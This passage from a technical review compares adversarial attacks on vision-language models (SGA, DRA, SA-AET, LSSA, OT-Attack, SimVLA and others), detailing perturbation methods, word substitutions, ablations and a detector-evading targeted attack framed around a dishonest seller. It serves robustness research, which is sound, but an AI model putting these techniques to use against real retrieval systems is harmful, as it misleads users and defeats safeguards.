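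The projection can't change the image's dot product with any of those captions. A caption at $(0.8,0.6,0)$ scores 0.48 against the image both before and after the projection, because the caption's third coordinate is zero and the image's third coordinate therefore adds nothing to the score. In general, $(Px)\cdot(Py)=x\cdot y$ whenever the caption embedding $y$ lies in the subspace. Dimensions that captions don't use therefore can't dominate the dot product, contrary to Jia and colleagues' suggestion that they might.

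The projection can still have an effect if $r$ is small enough to remove part of the caption embeddings too, or if the attacker rescales the embeddings to length 1 afterwards. Jia and colleagues mention neither. They describe the directions as a basis for the span of the caption embeddings. On Flickr30K, 40% of the test captions is 2,000 sentences, which is probably enough to span the whole embedding space of a few hundred dimensions. $P$ would then leave every embedding unchanged. Since the projection changes their results, the implementation presumably keeps only the strongest directions.

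They added the projection to DRA and varied the share of captions from 10% to 100%, with ALBEF as the surrogate and a limit of 8/255. Every share improved on DRA for all three targets. In text retrieval, the gain was 2.9 to 3.6 points on TCL and 0.9 to 2.8 points on CLIP-ViT. Sample size made no consistent difference, and 10% did about as well as the 40% they chose. All the captions came from the test set, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could use unrelated text.

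### Gains over SGA, and what happened in the reruns

Gao et al. and Jia et al. report these R@1 success rates on Flickr30K, with changes limited to 8/255 per pixel and one word per caption. Each cell gives text retrieval first, then image retrieval.

| Surrogate and target | SGA | DRA | SA-AET |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF to TCL | 87.88 / 88.05 | 91.57 / 91.17 | 96.42 / 96.02 |
| ALBEF to CLIP-ViT | 36.69 / 46.78 | 46.26 / 56.80 | 55.58 / 63.89 |
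| ALBEF to CLIP-CNN | 39.59 / 49.78 | 49.55 / 59.01 | 57.22 / 65.59 |
| CLIP-ViT to ALBEF | 22.42 / 34.59 | 27.84 / 42.84 | 36.60 / 50.44 |
| CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN | 53.26 / 61.10 | 64.88 / 69.50 | 71.01 / 74.10 |
| CLIP-CNN to CLIP-ViT | 39.02 / 51.45 | 48.47 / 59.12 | 54.11 / 64.21 |

On MSCOCO, the text-retrieval rates from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT are 63.72% for SGA, 69.25% for DRA and 76.57% for SA-AET. The MSCOCO row for Co-Attack with TCL as the surrogate is identical to the Flickr30K one. That must be a copying mistake, but it doesn't affect the comparison with SGA.

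*On Success and Simplicity* reruns all three attacks with the same limits for one of these transfers, ALBEF to CLIP-ViT on Flickr30K:

| Attack | Developers' figures | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| SGA | 36.69 / 46.78 | 42.94 / 55.19 |
| DRA | 46.26 / 56.80 | 44.79 / 57.49 |
| SA-AET | 55.58 / 63.89 | 55.21 / 63.56 |

DRA and SA-AET are within 1.5 points of their original results, but SGA does 6 to 8 points better, so DRA's lead over SGA shrinks from about 10 points to about 2. SA-AET still leads SGA by 12 points in text retrieval and 8 in image retrieval. It isn't clear which SGA baseline to trust, because Yu and colleagues' run at the same pixel limit gave results close to the lower figures.

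The gains also grow with the pixel budget. In the reruns from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, SA-AET's text-retrieval lead over SGA is 5.4 points at 2/255, 12.3 at 8/255 and 24.3 at 16/255. From CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, the lead is 1.5 points at 2/255, while Jia and colleagues report 14 points at 8/255. This pattern makes sense because a larger budget makes the triangle larger. At 2/255, no blend differs from the current image by more than two brightness levels, so its gradient is probably close to the current image's gradient.

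On BLIP, also at 2/255, DRA hardly improves on SGA. With examples made on ALBEF, it adds 1.1 points in text retrieval, while SA-AET adds 7.2. With CLIP-CNN as the surrogate, the gains are 1.6 and 0.6 points.

Three of the rerun's DRA figures at 2/255 are probably copying errors. With ALBEF as the source model, the rerun gives DRA text-retrieval rates of 36.69% on CLIP-ViT and 39.59% on CLIP-CNN, and an image-retrieval rate of 49.78% on CLIP-CNN. All three match, to the second decimal, the figures Gao and colleagues report for SGA at 8/255. DRA's gain over SGA on the CLIP models at 2/255 is therefore uncertain.

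### What the extra sampling costs

In each step, SGA makes five forward and backward passes. DRA adds five more for the trial steps and another five forward passes to compare them. Gao and colleagues measured the time per example, presumably in seconds, as 4.60 for DRA and 2.02 for SGA on ALBEF, and 1.23 and 0.78 on CLIP-CNN. Across the four surrogates, DRA takes 1.58 to 2.28 times as long as SGA.

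The rerun's results are consistent with this. Attacking the Flickr30K test set through ALBEF took 3,213 seconds with SGA, 6,238 with DRA and 8,040 with SA-AET. Peak memory was about 7,200 MiB for SGA, 7,300 for DRA and 9,700 for SA-AET. The SA-AET run used a different graphics card with twice the memory, so its time isn't directly comparable with the other two.

### Diversity, position or more computation

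In both papers, removing any single component at 8/255 weakened transfer. For DRA with ALBEF as the surrogate, the largest drop on TCL comes from removing the triangle sampling, and the largest drop on CLIP comes from going back to SGA's word choice. Much of DRA's gain on CLIP therefore comes from the captions rather than from diversity along the image's optimization path.

*On Success and Simplicity* provides a cleaner test of the image sampling, though only at 2/255. It runs each attack without the last text stage. SGA and DRA should then use the same altered captions and differ only in how they perturb the image. These are the text-retrieval rates at R@1 on Flickr30K, with ALBEF as the surrogate:

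| Attack without the last text stage | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 46.68 | 35.71 | 42.82 |
| DRA | 47.10 | 36.56 | 42.70 |
| SA-AET | 53.00 | 38.18 | 44.17 |

DRA's sampling changes results by less than a point on any target, and by less than 0.2 points in image retrieval. SA-AET's image attack helps, mainly on TCL, where it beats SGA by 6.3 points in text retrieval and 7.6 in image retrieval. This test can't separate the effect of the blends near the clean image from that of the caption subspace.

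The results at 8/255 allow a rough separation of the gains from the subspace and from the new sample position. On CLIP-ViT, adding the subspace to DRA raised text-retrieval success from 46.26% to 49.08%, while the full SA-AET reached 55.58%. The other 6.5 points presumably come from moving the samples toward the clean image, since the two attacks use the same caption weights. On TCL, the subspace added more than the new position did, 3.3 points compared with 1.6.

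More gradient samples don't explain these gains in any simple way. DRA's update still sums five gradients, as SGA's does, and the additional gradients only help to choose a blend. Varying the number of blends from three to seven changed DRA's text-retrieval rate on CLIP-ViT by less than 1 point and SA-AET's by less than 1.5 points. This result also fits poorly with the diversity explanation, which would predict some benefit from more samples. It suggests that text-guided selection contributes little too, although no run compares it with random selection.

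Extra computation in general is harder to rule out as the source of the gain for DRA than for SA-AET. DRA takes about twice as long as SGA, and in the rerun at 2/255 it gains 2.32 points in text retrieval from ALBEF to TCL. Lu and colleagues' second round of SGA gained slightly more on that transfer for a similar increase in computation. Replacing SGA's optimizer with one that seeks flat regions of the loss gains 1.95 points. Judging by Lu and colleagues' result, a second round of SGA would not match SA-AET's gain of 8.85 points.

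Gao and colleagues offer one direct measurement of overfitting, an estimate of how much information a network's weights hold. Other researchers use this quantity to predict how well a trained network generalizes. During an attack, the estimate falls and then rises sharply for SGA's images, but stays low for DRA's. But the weights don't change during an attack, so it is unclear what the rise means. Jia and colleagues instead compare the loss an attack causes on the target with the loss from an example made on the target itself. SA-AET scores higher than SGA and DRA on all twelve transfers, but this score is another measure of transfer and doesn't explain it.

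To test whether the random sampling is necessary, an attacker could run SGA but compute every gradient at a fixed blend, such as 61% clean image, 28% previous image and 11% current image. This would take about as long as SGA because it needs no trial steps or selection. If it transferred as well as SA-AET does without the caption subspace, the random sampling would be unnecessary. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues report such a run.

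## Other ways to build and match the image and caption sets

DRA and SA-AET take new image samples from the optimization path, while other attacks change SGA's image and caption sets, the weight of each image-caption pair, or the loss. *SA-Attack* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2023) adds reworded captions and distorted images to the sets. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (Liu, Zhou and He, 2025) introduces LSSA, which shuffles part of the image. *OT-Attack* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2023) replaces the equal weighting of image-caption pairs with unequal weights.

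All three keep SGA's limits of 2/255 per pixel and one word per caption. The table gives their R@1 success rates on Flickr30K with ALBEF as the surrogate, next to the SGA rates from the same paper. Each cell lists text retrieval first.

| Attack | TCL | TCL, SGA | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-ViT, SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Attack | 48.16 / 57.90 | 46.05 / 55.36 | 35.34 / 47.13 | 32.88 / 44.04 |
| OT-Attack | 52.37 / 61.05 | 45.42 / 55.25 | 34.85 / 47.10 | 33.38 / 44.16 |
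| LSSA | 59.43 / 65.62 | 44.68 / 55.57 | 36.32 / 48.49 | 33.25 / 44.20 |

All three attacks beat SGA, but on CLIP-ViT they lead by at most about three points in text retrieval and four in image retrieval. Most of the effect on that target comes from the word changes, and each attack still changes only one word.

### Rewording the captions

SA-Attack keeps SGA's order of text, image, text and its first text stage. In the image stage, the attacker makes four variants of the original caption and four of the altered one by replacing words with synonyms or randomly inserting, swapping or deleting words. PGD then pushes the image away from the original caption and all eight variants.

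In the final text stage, the attacker makes four distorted copies each of the clean image and the altered image. Each copy is made by cutting the image into blocks and applying a random operation to each block, such as a shift, a flip, a rotation or added noise. The attacker keeps the replacement word that fits the clean image and the eight copies worst.

Replacing a word with a synonym should preserve the match between image and caption, and a caption with one word missing usually still describes the image. Objects also tend to stay recognizable after parts of the image are moved or rotated. Swapping the positions of two words is riskier, since "a dog chases a man" can become "a man chases a dog". He and colleagues don't measure how often the altered images and captions still match.

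The reworded captions probably change the image attack very little. As in SGA, the captions influence the image only through the sum of their directions, so eight variants can only turn that vector slightly. Adding the original caption to the sum may matter as much as the rewording, because SGA sums only the altered captions.

The ablations don't show where the two-point gain over SGA comes from, because they never set the number of caption variants or distorted image copies to zero. Text-retrieval success from ALBEF to TCL is 48.16%, 47.73% and 48.05% with 4, 8 and 12 variants of each caption, and 48.16%, 47.84% and 46.47% with 4, 8 and 12 distorted copies of each image. The largest gain is from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN, where text-retrieval success rises from 39.59% to 45.72%. In the other eleven transfers it rises by 0.1 to 3.2 points.

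Taken literally, the published procedure would also break the pixel limit. It first adds noise of up to 0.05, about 13 brightness levels. It then clips each altered image to within 2/255 of itself, which has no effect, instead of to within 2/255 of the clean image. The code presumably clips correctly, because SGA's success rate on TCL nearly doubles when the limit rises to 8/255 and SA-Attack's results show no such jump.

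### Shuffling a quarter of the image

LSSA changes the images that the attacker uses to compute gradients. At each PGD step, the attacker picks a block half as wide and half as high as the image, cuts it into four equal pieces and shuffles them within the block. The attacker does this 20 times, averages the gradients and adds momentum. If the block is always one of the four quadrants, as the tests of shuffle position suggest, the attacker can produce only 93 different images, including the unshuffled one.

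Three quarters of the picture stays in place, and the shuffled quarter keeps all its content, so a caption like "a man in a red hat plays the guitar" should still fit. The caption may no longer fit if the cut goes through the man's face, or if the caption describes where things are.

The pieces also happen to line up with the patches that ALBEF's encoder reads. ALBEF's images are 384 pixels wide, so each piece is 96 pixels wide, or exactly six 16-pixel patches. At the original scale, the shuffle therefore moves only whole patches. On CLIP-ViT, the pieces are 56 pixels wide, or three and a half patches, so some cuts go through patches.

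Liu and colleagues first tried shuffling blocks across the whole image, an idea from adversarial training. Adding this to SGA raised the attack's text-retrieval success rate on TCL from 44.68% to 48.26% but lowered it on ALBEF itself from 97.24% to 91.97%. Local shuffling reached 56.16% on TCL and 96.45% on ALBEF. They conclude that retrieval depends on the image's spatial layout, which global shuffling destroys.

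That comparison may favor the local shuffle. The local shuffle's results are identical to those they report elsewhere for LSSA without sampled images, which presumably include momentum, but it isn't clear whether the global shuffle's results do too. Without momentum, a local shuffle reached only 52.79% on TCL in their ablation.

### Choosing words against the clean and the altered image

LSSA drops SGA's opening text stage. The attacker perturbs the image using the original captions, then chooses the replacement word with

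$$t'=\arg\max_{\tau\in B[t,\epsilon_t]}\ \lambda J(v,\tau)+\frac{1-\lambda}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}J(v_i,\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how badly an image matches a caption, $v$ is the clean image and $v_1,\dots,v_M$ are random images close to the altered one. Liu and colleagues set $M=20$ and $\lambda=0.5$, so the clean image counts as much as the 20 samples together.

Their ablation adds one change at a time, again from ALBEF to TCL on Flickr30K:

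| Version | TR R@1 | IR R@1 |
|---|---|---|
| SGA | 44.68 | 55.57 |
| SGA without the opening text stage | 45.42 | 56.90 |
| ... with sampled images | 48.16 | 58.52 |
| ... with local shuffling | 52.79 | 61.07 |
| ... with both | 56.16 | 64.52 |
| ... with both and momentum (LSSA) | 59.43 | 65.62 |

LSSA leads SGA by 14.75 points in text retrieval and 10.05 in image retrieval. Shuffling and sampling account for 10.74 points of the lead in text retrieval and 7.62 in image retrieval, while momentum accounts for 3.27 and 1.10, respectively.

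The benefits of momentum and shuffling partly overlap. Without momentum, adding the shuffle to the sampled images gains 8.00 points in text retrieval. With momentum, it gains 4.69 points on TCL and only 1.33 on CLIP-ViT. Similarly, momentum adds about 6.6 points on TCL without shuffling, twice what it adds to the complete attack. Since SGA ran without momentum, part of the main reported gain over SGA comes from an optimizer that any of these attacks could use. Lu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues also found that momentum can improve transfer.

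Text-retrieval success on TCL rises from 56.16% with no sampled images to 59.33% with one, and is still 59.33% with 30. Since one sample is enough, the gain probably comes from scoring each word against the clean image as well as the altered one. In the tests of $\lambda$, the attack transferred best to TCL at 0.5 and less well when it used only the clean image or only the samples.

Gao and colleagues, working independently of Liu, Zhou and He, also found that giving the clean image more weight when choosing words improved transfer, though mainly on CLIP. SA-Attack uses the clean image in the same way, but no ablation isolates the effect.

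It is hard to judge how much of LSSA's gain comes from extra computation, because Liu and colleagues give no running times and don't test SGA with 20 unshuffled, noisy copies. If the attacker resizes each shuffled copy to SGA's five scales, as the setup implies, a step takes 100 forward and backward passes instead of five. The gain also holds on MSCOCO, where attacks transferred from ALBEF to TCL improve by 10.41 points in text retrieval and 7.97 in image retrieval.

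They also compare LSSA only with attacks up to SGA. A rough comparison with SA-AET is possible at 8/255 on Flickr30K, because the SGA baselines for the transfers below differ by less than two points between the two sets of experiments:

| Surrogate and target | SA-AET | LSSA |
|---|---|---|
| ALBEF to TCL | 96.42 / 96.02 | 96.00 / 96.07 |
| ALBEF to CLIP-ViT | 55.58 / 63.89 | 54.36 / 60.60 |
| CLIP-ViT to ALBEF | 36.60 / 50.44 | 45.88 / 57.18 |
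| CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN | 71.01 / 74.10 | 77.27 / 80.96 |
| CLIP-CNN to CLIP-ViT | 54.11 / 64.21 | 64.17 / 69.10 |

LSSA does about as well as SA-AET or slightly worse with ALBEF as the surrogate, but 5 to 10 points better with a CLIP surrogate.

### Matching copies to captions with optimal transport

Han and colleagues argue that SGA's equal weighting wastes effort, because one copy of the image may fit one caption well and the others badly. They set the weights with optimal transport, a method for calculating how much each source should send to each destination to minimize the total shipping cost.

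Here the sources are the $n$ image copies and the destinations are the $m$ captions. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between copy $i$ and caption $j$, moving weight between them costs $1-S_{ij}$, so a good match is cheap. With equal shares for all copies and all captions, which is the usual choice, the plan solves

$$\min_{w}\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(1-S_{ij})\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_j w_{ij}=\tfrac1n,\quad \sum_i w_{ij}=\tfrac1m,\quad w_{ij}\ge 0$$

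PGD then changes the image to raise this minimum cost, and the attacker computes a new plan at the next step. SGA's equal weights, $w_{ij}=1/(nm)$, also satisfy the constraints but usually don't minimize the cost.

Take two copies of a photograph, A and B, and two captions with these similarities:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Copy B | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Each copy must send out a weight of 0.5, and each caption must receive 0.5. If A sends $x$ to caption 1, it sends $0.5-x$ to caption 2, and B has to send $0.5-x$ to caption 1 and $x$ to caption 2. The total cost is

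$$0.2x+0.5(0.5-x)+0.4(0.5-x)+0.3x=0.45-0.4x$$

SGA's equal weights correspond to $x=0.25$ and have a cost of 0.35. The lowest-cost plan has $x=0.5$ and a cost of 0.25. It matches A with caption 1 and B with caption 2, so PGD uses only those two pairs.

OT-Attack uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, which finds an approximate plan quickly. It starts with a weight of $\exp(-(1-S_{ij})/\lambda)$ for each pair and rescales the rows and columns in turn until they have the right totals. A smaller $\lambda$, which is unrelated to the one in LSSA, concentrates the plan on more similar pairs. In the example, $\lambda=0.1$ gives the good pairs a weight of 0.44 each and the others 0.06. With $\lambda=1$ the weights are 0.27 and 0.23, almost the same as SGA's. Han and colleagues call $\lambda$ small but don't give its value.

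Optimal transport gives every caption the same total weight, so the attacker can't concentrate on the caption that is hardest to push away. The plan only determines which copy is used against which caption. Suppose copy A has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to the two captions, and copy B has 0.7 and 0.5. Caption 1 is harder to push away because it is more similar to both copies, yet every permitted plan has the same transport cost of 0.35, so the exact method doesn't favor any of them.

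Real copies may often be closer to this second case. Han and colleagues motivate the method with zooming, which enlarges part of a picture and cuts off the rest. But their copies, like SGA's, show the whole picture at different sizes, so a copy that fits one caption well probably fits the others too.

OT-Attack also changes the image set by adding a sixth copy at twice the original size and flipping images horizontally. A flipped image should still match its caption unless the caption mentions left or right or the picture contains writing. Han and colleagues don't report SGA with both additions, or OT-Attack without them, so OT-Attack's gain over SGA of 6.95 points in text retrieval from ALBEF to TCL could come from the flips. On MSCOCO, the gain for the same transfer is 4.88 points.

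They do report that SGA's transfer from ALBEF to TCL first rises and then falls as the image set grows from one copy to nine, and they argue that optimal transport prevents this overfitting. Testing the argument would require running both attacks on the same enlarged sets. So far, only one group has supported the transport plan, and no ablation isolates its effect. SA-Attack wouldn't count as independent support, because the two papers share three authors.

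### Adding contrastive terms to the loss

*Exploring Transferability of Multimodal Adversarial Samples for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) changes more of SGA at once. Its attack, VLP-Attack, represents each caption word as probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The attacker can adjust these probabilities in small steps, and so can optimize image and text simultaneously. Penalties on clumsy wording and on changes in meaning replace the one-word limit. On Flickr30K the attack changes 14.6% of the words or word pieces, compared with 10.8% for SGA.

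The main addition is a contrastive loss, with which VLP-Attack reverses the aim of pretraining. Between modalities, it pushes the altered image away from the original caption and rephrasings of it, which come from translating the caption into another language and back. It also pushes the altered caption away from the clean image and transformed copies of it. Within the image modality, it pushes the altered image away from transformed copies $u_1,\dots,u_K$ of the clean image and toward a random other photograph $p$, by maximizing

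$$\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(v',p)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(v',p)/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\mathrm{sim}(v',u_k)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes close matches from distant ones. Unlike SGA's plain sum, this loss presses hardest on whatever still matches best. With $\tau=0.1$, a copy with a similarity of 0.8 gets about seven times the weight of one with 0.6.

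The experiments use CLIP-ViT as the surrogate, 10 steps and a limit of 16/255, eight times SGA's. Wang and colleagues also measure success as the drop in recall over all queries, so their rates aren't comparable with those above. The targets include BLIP-2, a later model that connects an image encoder to a language model. These are the R@1 results on Flickr30K:

| Attack | ALBEF | TCL | BLIP | BLIP-2 |
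|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 27.9 / 32.4 | 30.3 / 34.7 | 25.0 / 34.0 | 10.7 / 18.2 |
| VLP-Attack, no contrastive terms | 27.6 / 20.3 | 14.5 / 19.6 | 28.6 / 37.2 | 5.5 / 11.5 |
| VLP-Attack, between modalities only | 31.0 / 32.6 | 30.1 / 34.7 | 41.8 / 41.4 | 6.9 / 14.0 |
| VLP-Attack, within images only | 30.6 / 33.1 | 29.4 / 31.6 | 37.4 / 38.2 | 10.1 / 18.9 |
| VLP-Attack, both | 35.2 / 38.9 | 32.3 / 37.4 | 44.7 / 43.6 | 11.5 / 20.5 |

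Without the contrastive terms, VLP-Attack does worse than SGA on every target except BLIP. Optimizing image and text together is therefore not an improvement by itself, and the attack relies heavily on the contrastive terms. Either term alone recovers most of the lost performance on TCL, while the within-image term helps more on BLIP-2.

Removing a loss term also removes the rephrased captions or transformed images that come with it, so the gain could come from those extra views rather than from the contrastive form of the loss. A fair test would use the same views in SGA's plain sum.

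On BLIP-2, raising the number of steps from 10 to 50 increases attack success on text retrieval from 11.5% to 25.4%, a larger gain than the 6.0 points from the contrastive terms. The longer runs also use a different step size, and Wang and colleagues didn't give SGA the same extra steps.

Zheng and colleagues' results support using contrastive losses, but *On Success and Simplicity* found that these losses mostly help against the surrogate model.

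### Pulling an image toward several target texts

An attacker can also use several captions as targets, as in the Proxy Targeted Attack from *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In one of the paper's examples, a dishonest seller wants a product photo to appear when people search for handbags, but controls only the image and can't know how buyers will word their searches.

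An image optimized to match a single text can match similar texts poorly. For example, an image built to match "A photo of an elephant" ranks first for that query but drops sharply for "A walking elephant". The Proxy Targeted Attack therefore optimizes the image to match several plausible texts. It also keeps the image's embedding close to those of several ordinary images, so a filter for unusual embeddings is less likely to catch the image.

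The analysis behind the method shows why these two aims conflict. For an embedding $z$ and a random target text with embedding $y$, average $\bar y$ and spread $\sigma_T$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z-y\|^2=\|z-\bar y\|^2+\sigma_T$$

so approaching many texts amounts to approaching their average. SGA's sum of captions works in the same way, except that SGA pushes the image away. If the average squared distance to ordinary images may be at most $\beta$, the smallest achievable average squared distance to the targets is

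$$\big(\max\{\|\Delta\|-\sqrt{\beta-\sigma_S},\,0\}\big)^2+\sigma_T$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the average target text and the average ordinary image, and $\sigma_S$ is the spread of the ordinary images. With a gap of 1 and $\beta-\sigma_S=0.36$, the first term is $0.4^2=0.16$. Loosening the limit to $\beta-\sigma_S=0.64$ lowers it to 0.04, but the image becomes easier to detect. The formula treats the embedding as something the attacker can move freely, and a real pixel budget may not allow the best position.

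These experiments test whether an image works for similar texts on the same model, so they don't show that several targets improve transfer to another model. However, the ordinary images did help the attack avoid detection. The detection test used LanguageBind, a model that aligns several kinds of data with language, and ranked each altered image by how unusual its embedding was among 100 reference points. With a nearest-neighbour detector, images aimed at a single text ranked in the most unusual 1% on average. Images from the Proxy Targeted Attack looked more ordinary, with an average rank of 35.64% in classification and 9.30% in retrieval. Another detector, Isolation Forest, ranked the attack's retrieval images as more unusual, at 3.07% on average.

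## Whether cross-modal guidance overfits the surrogate model

Most successors to SGA add guidance through more captions, more copies of the image or more terms in the loss. This guidance all comes from the surrogate's encoders, so an attacker who follows it more closely may only learn what breaks that one model. Two attacks from 2026 try to depend less on the surrogate. SimVLA, from *On Success and Simplicity*, changes the first two stages of the text-image-text pipeline and drops the last. DeBias-Attack, from Yu and colleagues, updates the caption after every image step and corrects the image gradient.

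### SimVLA's three changes

BERT-Attack chooses the word to replace from the caption alone. That word may matter to the sentence but have little to do with the picture. SimVLA compares the caption with the image instead. It makes four copies of the clean image $v$, adds random noise $\eta_i$ of up to 32 brightness levels to each, and averages their embeddings:

$$\bar f(v)=\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}f_I(v+\eta_i)$$

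Let $S(t)$ be the set of captions made by masking one word of $t$ at a time. The attacker finds the masked caption that lies farthest from the averaged image embedding:

$$\tau^*=\arg\max_{\tau\in S(t)}\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar f(v)\,\|\,f_T(\tau)\big)$$

The attacker replaces the word masked in $\tau^*$. BERT proposes substitutes as before, and the attacker keeps the one that gives the caption the lowest cosine similarity to $\bar f(v)$.

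In the image stage, SimVLA addresses words that describe nothing in the picture. *On Success and Simplicity* gives the example of a photo of a dog playing with a ball, with a caption that also mentions the dog's owner. Pushing the image away from "owner" wastes part of the pixel budget. SimVLA therefore masks each word of the altered caption $t'$ in turn and looks for the word that matters least to the match with the image. Written as a formula, the rule is

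$$\tau^-=\arg\min_{\tau\in S(t')}\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar f(v)\,\|\,f_T(\tau)\big)$$

The attacker deletes the word masked in $\tau^-$ and uses the shortened captions $t_i^R$ to guide the image:

$$v'=\arg\max_{v'\in B[v,\epsilon]}-\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{f_I(v')\cdot f_T(t_i^R)}{\|f_I(v')\|\,\|f_T(t_i^R)\|}$$

This keeps SGA's caption set but replaces its resized image copies with noisy ones. SimVLA then stops, so its final captions are the ones from the first stage.

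### What each change contributes

SimVLA also borrows an optimizer, MIM-PGIA, which combines momentum with a search for flat regions of the loss. Before each gradient computation, it uses the difference between earlier gradients to estimate where the attack would be weaker nearby, and computes the gradient there. The ablations include runs with plain PGD, which separate the optimizer's contribution from that of the pipeline. These are R@1 success rates on Flickr30K with ALBEF as the surrogate, at most 2/255 per pixel and one word per caption, with text retrieval first:

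| Version | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimVLA | 63.65 / 72.88 | 52.52 / 60.24 | 56.69 / 65.88 |
| SimVLA with PGD | 59.43 / 69.52 | 50.67 / 59.16 | 55.09 / 65.08 |
| ... word chosen from text alone | 55.74 / 66.83 | 41.23 / 56.28 | 49.57 / 60.53 |
| ... no word deleted | 58.48 / 68.90 | 50.55 / 58.70 | 55.83 / 65.50 |
| ... last text stage restored | 59.33 / 68.50 | 45.28 / 55.86 | 51.17 / 62.15 |
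| SA-AET | 54.69 / 64.19 | 37.81 / 50.48 | 45.40 / 54.57 |
| SA-AET with MIM-PGIA | 55.95 / 65.05 | 38.16 / 49.84 | 46.50 / 55.67 |

On the CLIP models, the optimizer adds less than two points, and SimVLA with plain PGD still beats SA-AET by 8.7 to 12.9 points. On TCL, the optimizer accounts for 4.22 points of SimVLA's 8.96-point lead in text retrieval, but giving SA-AET the same optimizer raises its rate there by only 1.26 points.

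Using the image to help choose the word makes the largest difference, 9.44 points in text retrieval on CLIP-ViT and 3.69 on TCL. Averaging the image and text embeddings works nearly as well as using the image alone on CLIP-ViT (50.80% against 52.52% with the full attack) and slightly better on TCL.

This gain may partly come from captions that are more clearly wrong. The word that ties a caption most closely to the picture often names its main object, and replacing "dog" damages a caption more than replacing "under". *On Success and Simplicity* reports that SimVLA's substitutes are about as similar to the original words as SGA's, with average similarities of 0.951 and 0.942, but these averages don't account for how much each word matters to the caption. There are also no success rates for SimVLA's word changes or pixel changes alone. Halving the pixel limit to 1/255 suggests how much the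 pixel changes contribute, since it lowers the attack's success rate in text retrieval by only 4.91 points on CLIP-ViT but by 17.39 on TCL.

Deleting an irrelevant word has almost no effect, gaining at most one point on TCL and CLIP-ViT and slightly lowering both rates on CLIP-CNN. *On Success and Simplicity* calls this step necessary, but two apparent runs of the same ablation elsewhere in its results differ by 1.3 points, which is more than any gain from the deletion. Different surrogates agree on which word to delete in 35% to 56% of captions, compared with about 9% for random choices. However, the altered caption contains a word that the attacker chose because it fits the picture badly. If "wolf" has replaced "dog", masking "wolf" may well bring the caption closest to the image, and SimVLA would then delete its own substitute instead of an irrelevant word such as "owner".

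The three changes don't explain all of SimVLA's lead over SGA either. When SimVLA uses PGD and chooses the word from text alone, it is nearly the same attack as SGA without its last text stage, but it reaches 55.74% on TCL, compared with 46.68% for that version of SGA. Word deletion adds about a point, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from using noisy copies of the image instead of resized ones, though no ablation tests this.

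### Why the last text stage can hurt

*On Success and Simplicity* concludes that SGA's last text stage overfits the surrogate model, ALBEF, and argues for dropping it. On ALBEF, the stage lowers the average similarity between altered images and captions from −0.083 to −0.093, but SGA transfers better to CLIP-ViT without it. The paper suggests that repeating the text attack adds too many gradient computations on the surrogate.

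The gradient explanation can't be right, because BERT-Attack doesn't compute gradients. The last stage also restarts from the original caption, so it doesn't optimize the earlier substitution any further.

A likelier explanation is that the stage compares words with the wrong image. It picks the word that ALBEF scores as the worst match for the altered image. But the pixel changes have little effect on how a CLIP model encodes the image, so a word that matches the clean image badly is the better choice. This should matter less on TCL, where the pixel changes transfer better.

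The ablations fit this explanation. For SimVLA with PGD, restoring the last stage lowers attack success in text retrieval by 5.39 points on CLIP-ViT but only 0.10 on TCL. Another test attacks the image first and then the text, so the text attack has to use the altered image. For the full SimVLA, this order lowers text-retrieval attack success by 10.92 points on CLIP-ViT and 6.75 on CLIP-CNN, but only 1.21 on TCL.

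DRA and SA-AET provide a further check. Their last stage gives the clean image 60% of the weight when scoring words, so removing that stage should change little. Without it, SA-AET's six R@1 rates on the three targets fall by half a point on average, although *On Success and Simplicity* states that all three older attacks benefit on average. DRA gains 1.3 points on average, but nearly all of that comes from CLIP-CNN, where the rates given for the complete DRA are probably copying errors, since they are identical to those that Gao and colleagues published for SGA at 8/255. SGA, which scores words only against the altered image, gains about 4.3 points. The harm therefore seems to come from ignoring the clean image when choosing words, not from having a second text stage.

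### SimVLA's gain and cost

*On Success and Simplicity* reports that SimVLA beats the best earlier attack by 8.01 to 14.71 points at R@1 across all surrogates and targets on Flickr30K, though its detailed results include one slightly larger gap of 14.83 points, in image retrieval from CLIP-CNN to TCL. On MSCOCO, SimVLA leads SA-AET by 5.71 to 13.83 points. SimVLA does less damage to the surrogate, as one would expect from an attack that fits it less closely. On ALBEF, its attack success rate for text retrieval at R@10 is 83.10%, versus 91.90% for both SGA and SA-AET.

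SimVLA's advantage over SA-AET shrinks as the pixel limit grows. When attacks transfer from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, its text-retrieval lead is 14.71 points at 2/255, 8.10 at 8/255 and 0.90 at 16/255. This is consistent with SimVLA mainly improving the choice of words, since a larger pixel limit gives the image attack more influence.

SimVLA takes 2,873 seconds and 4,504 MiB of graphics memory to attack the Flickr30K test set through ALBEF. That is 35.73% of SA-AET's time and 46.26% of its memory, but SA-AET ran on a different graphics card. SGA ran on the same card as SimVLA, which used 11% less time and 37% less memory. Part of the time difference comes from dropping the last text stage, which shortens SGA's run by 179 of its 3,213 seconds.

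### Testing the gradient on images without content

Yu and colleagues looked for overfitting in the image gradient. They called the part of an update that reflects the surrogate more than the image "surrogate-specific bias". Using the same objective each time, they built perturbations on CLIP-ViT from three kinds of input: the original image, random noise redrawn at every step, and the average of all images in the dataset. They then added each perturbation to the original image and tested the result on the other models.

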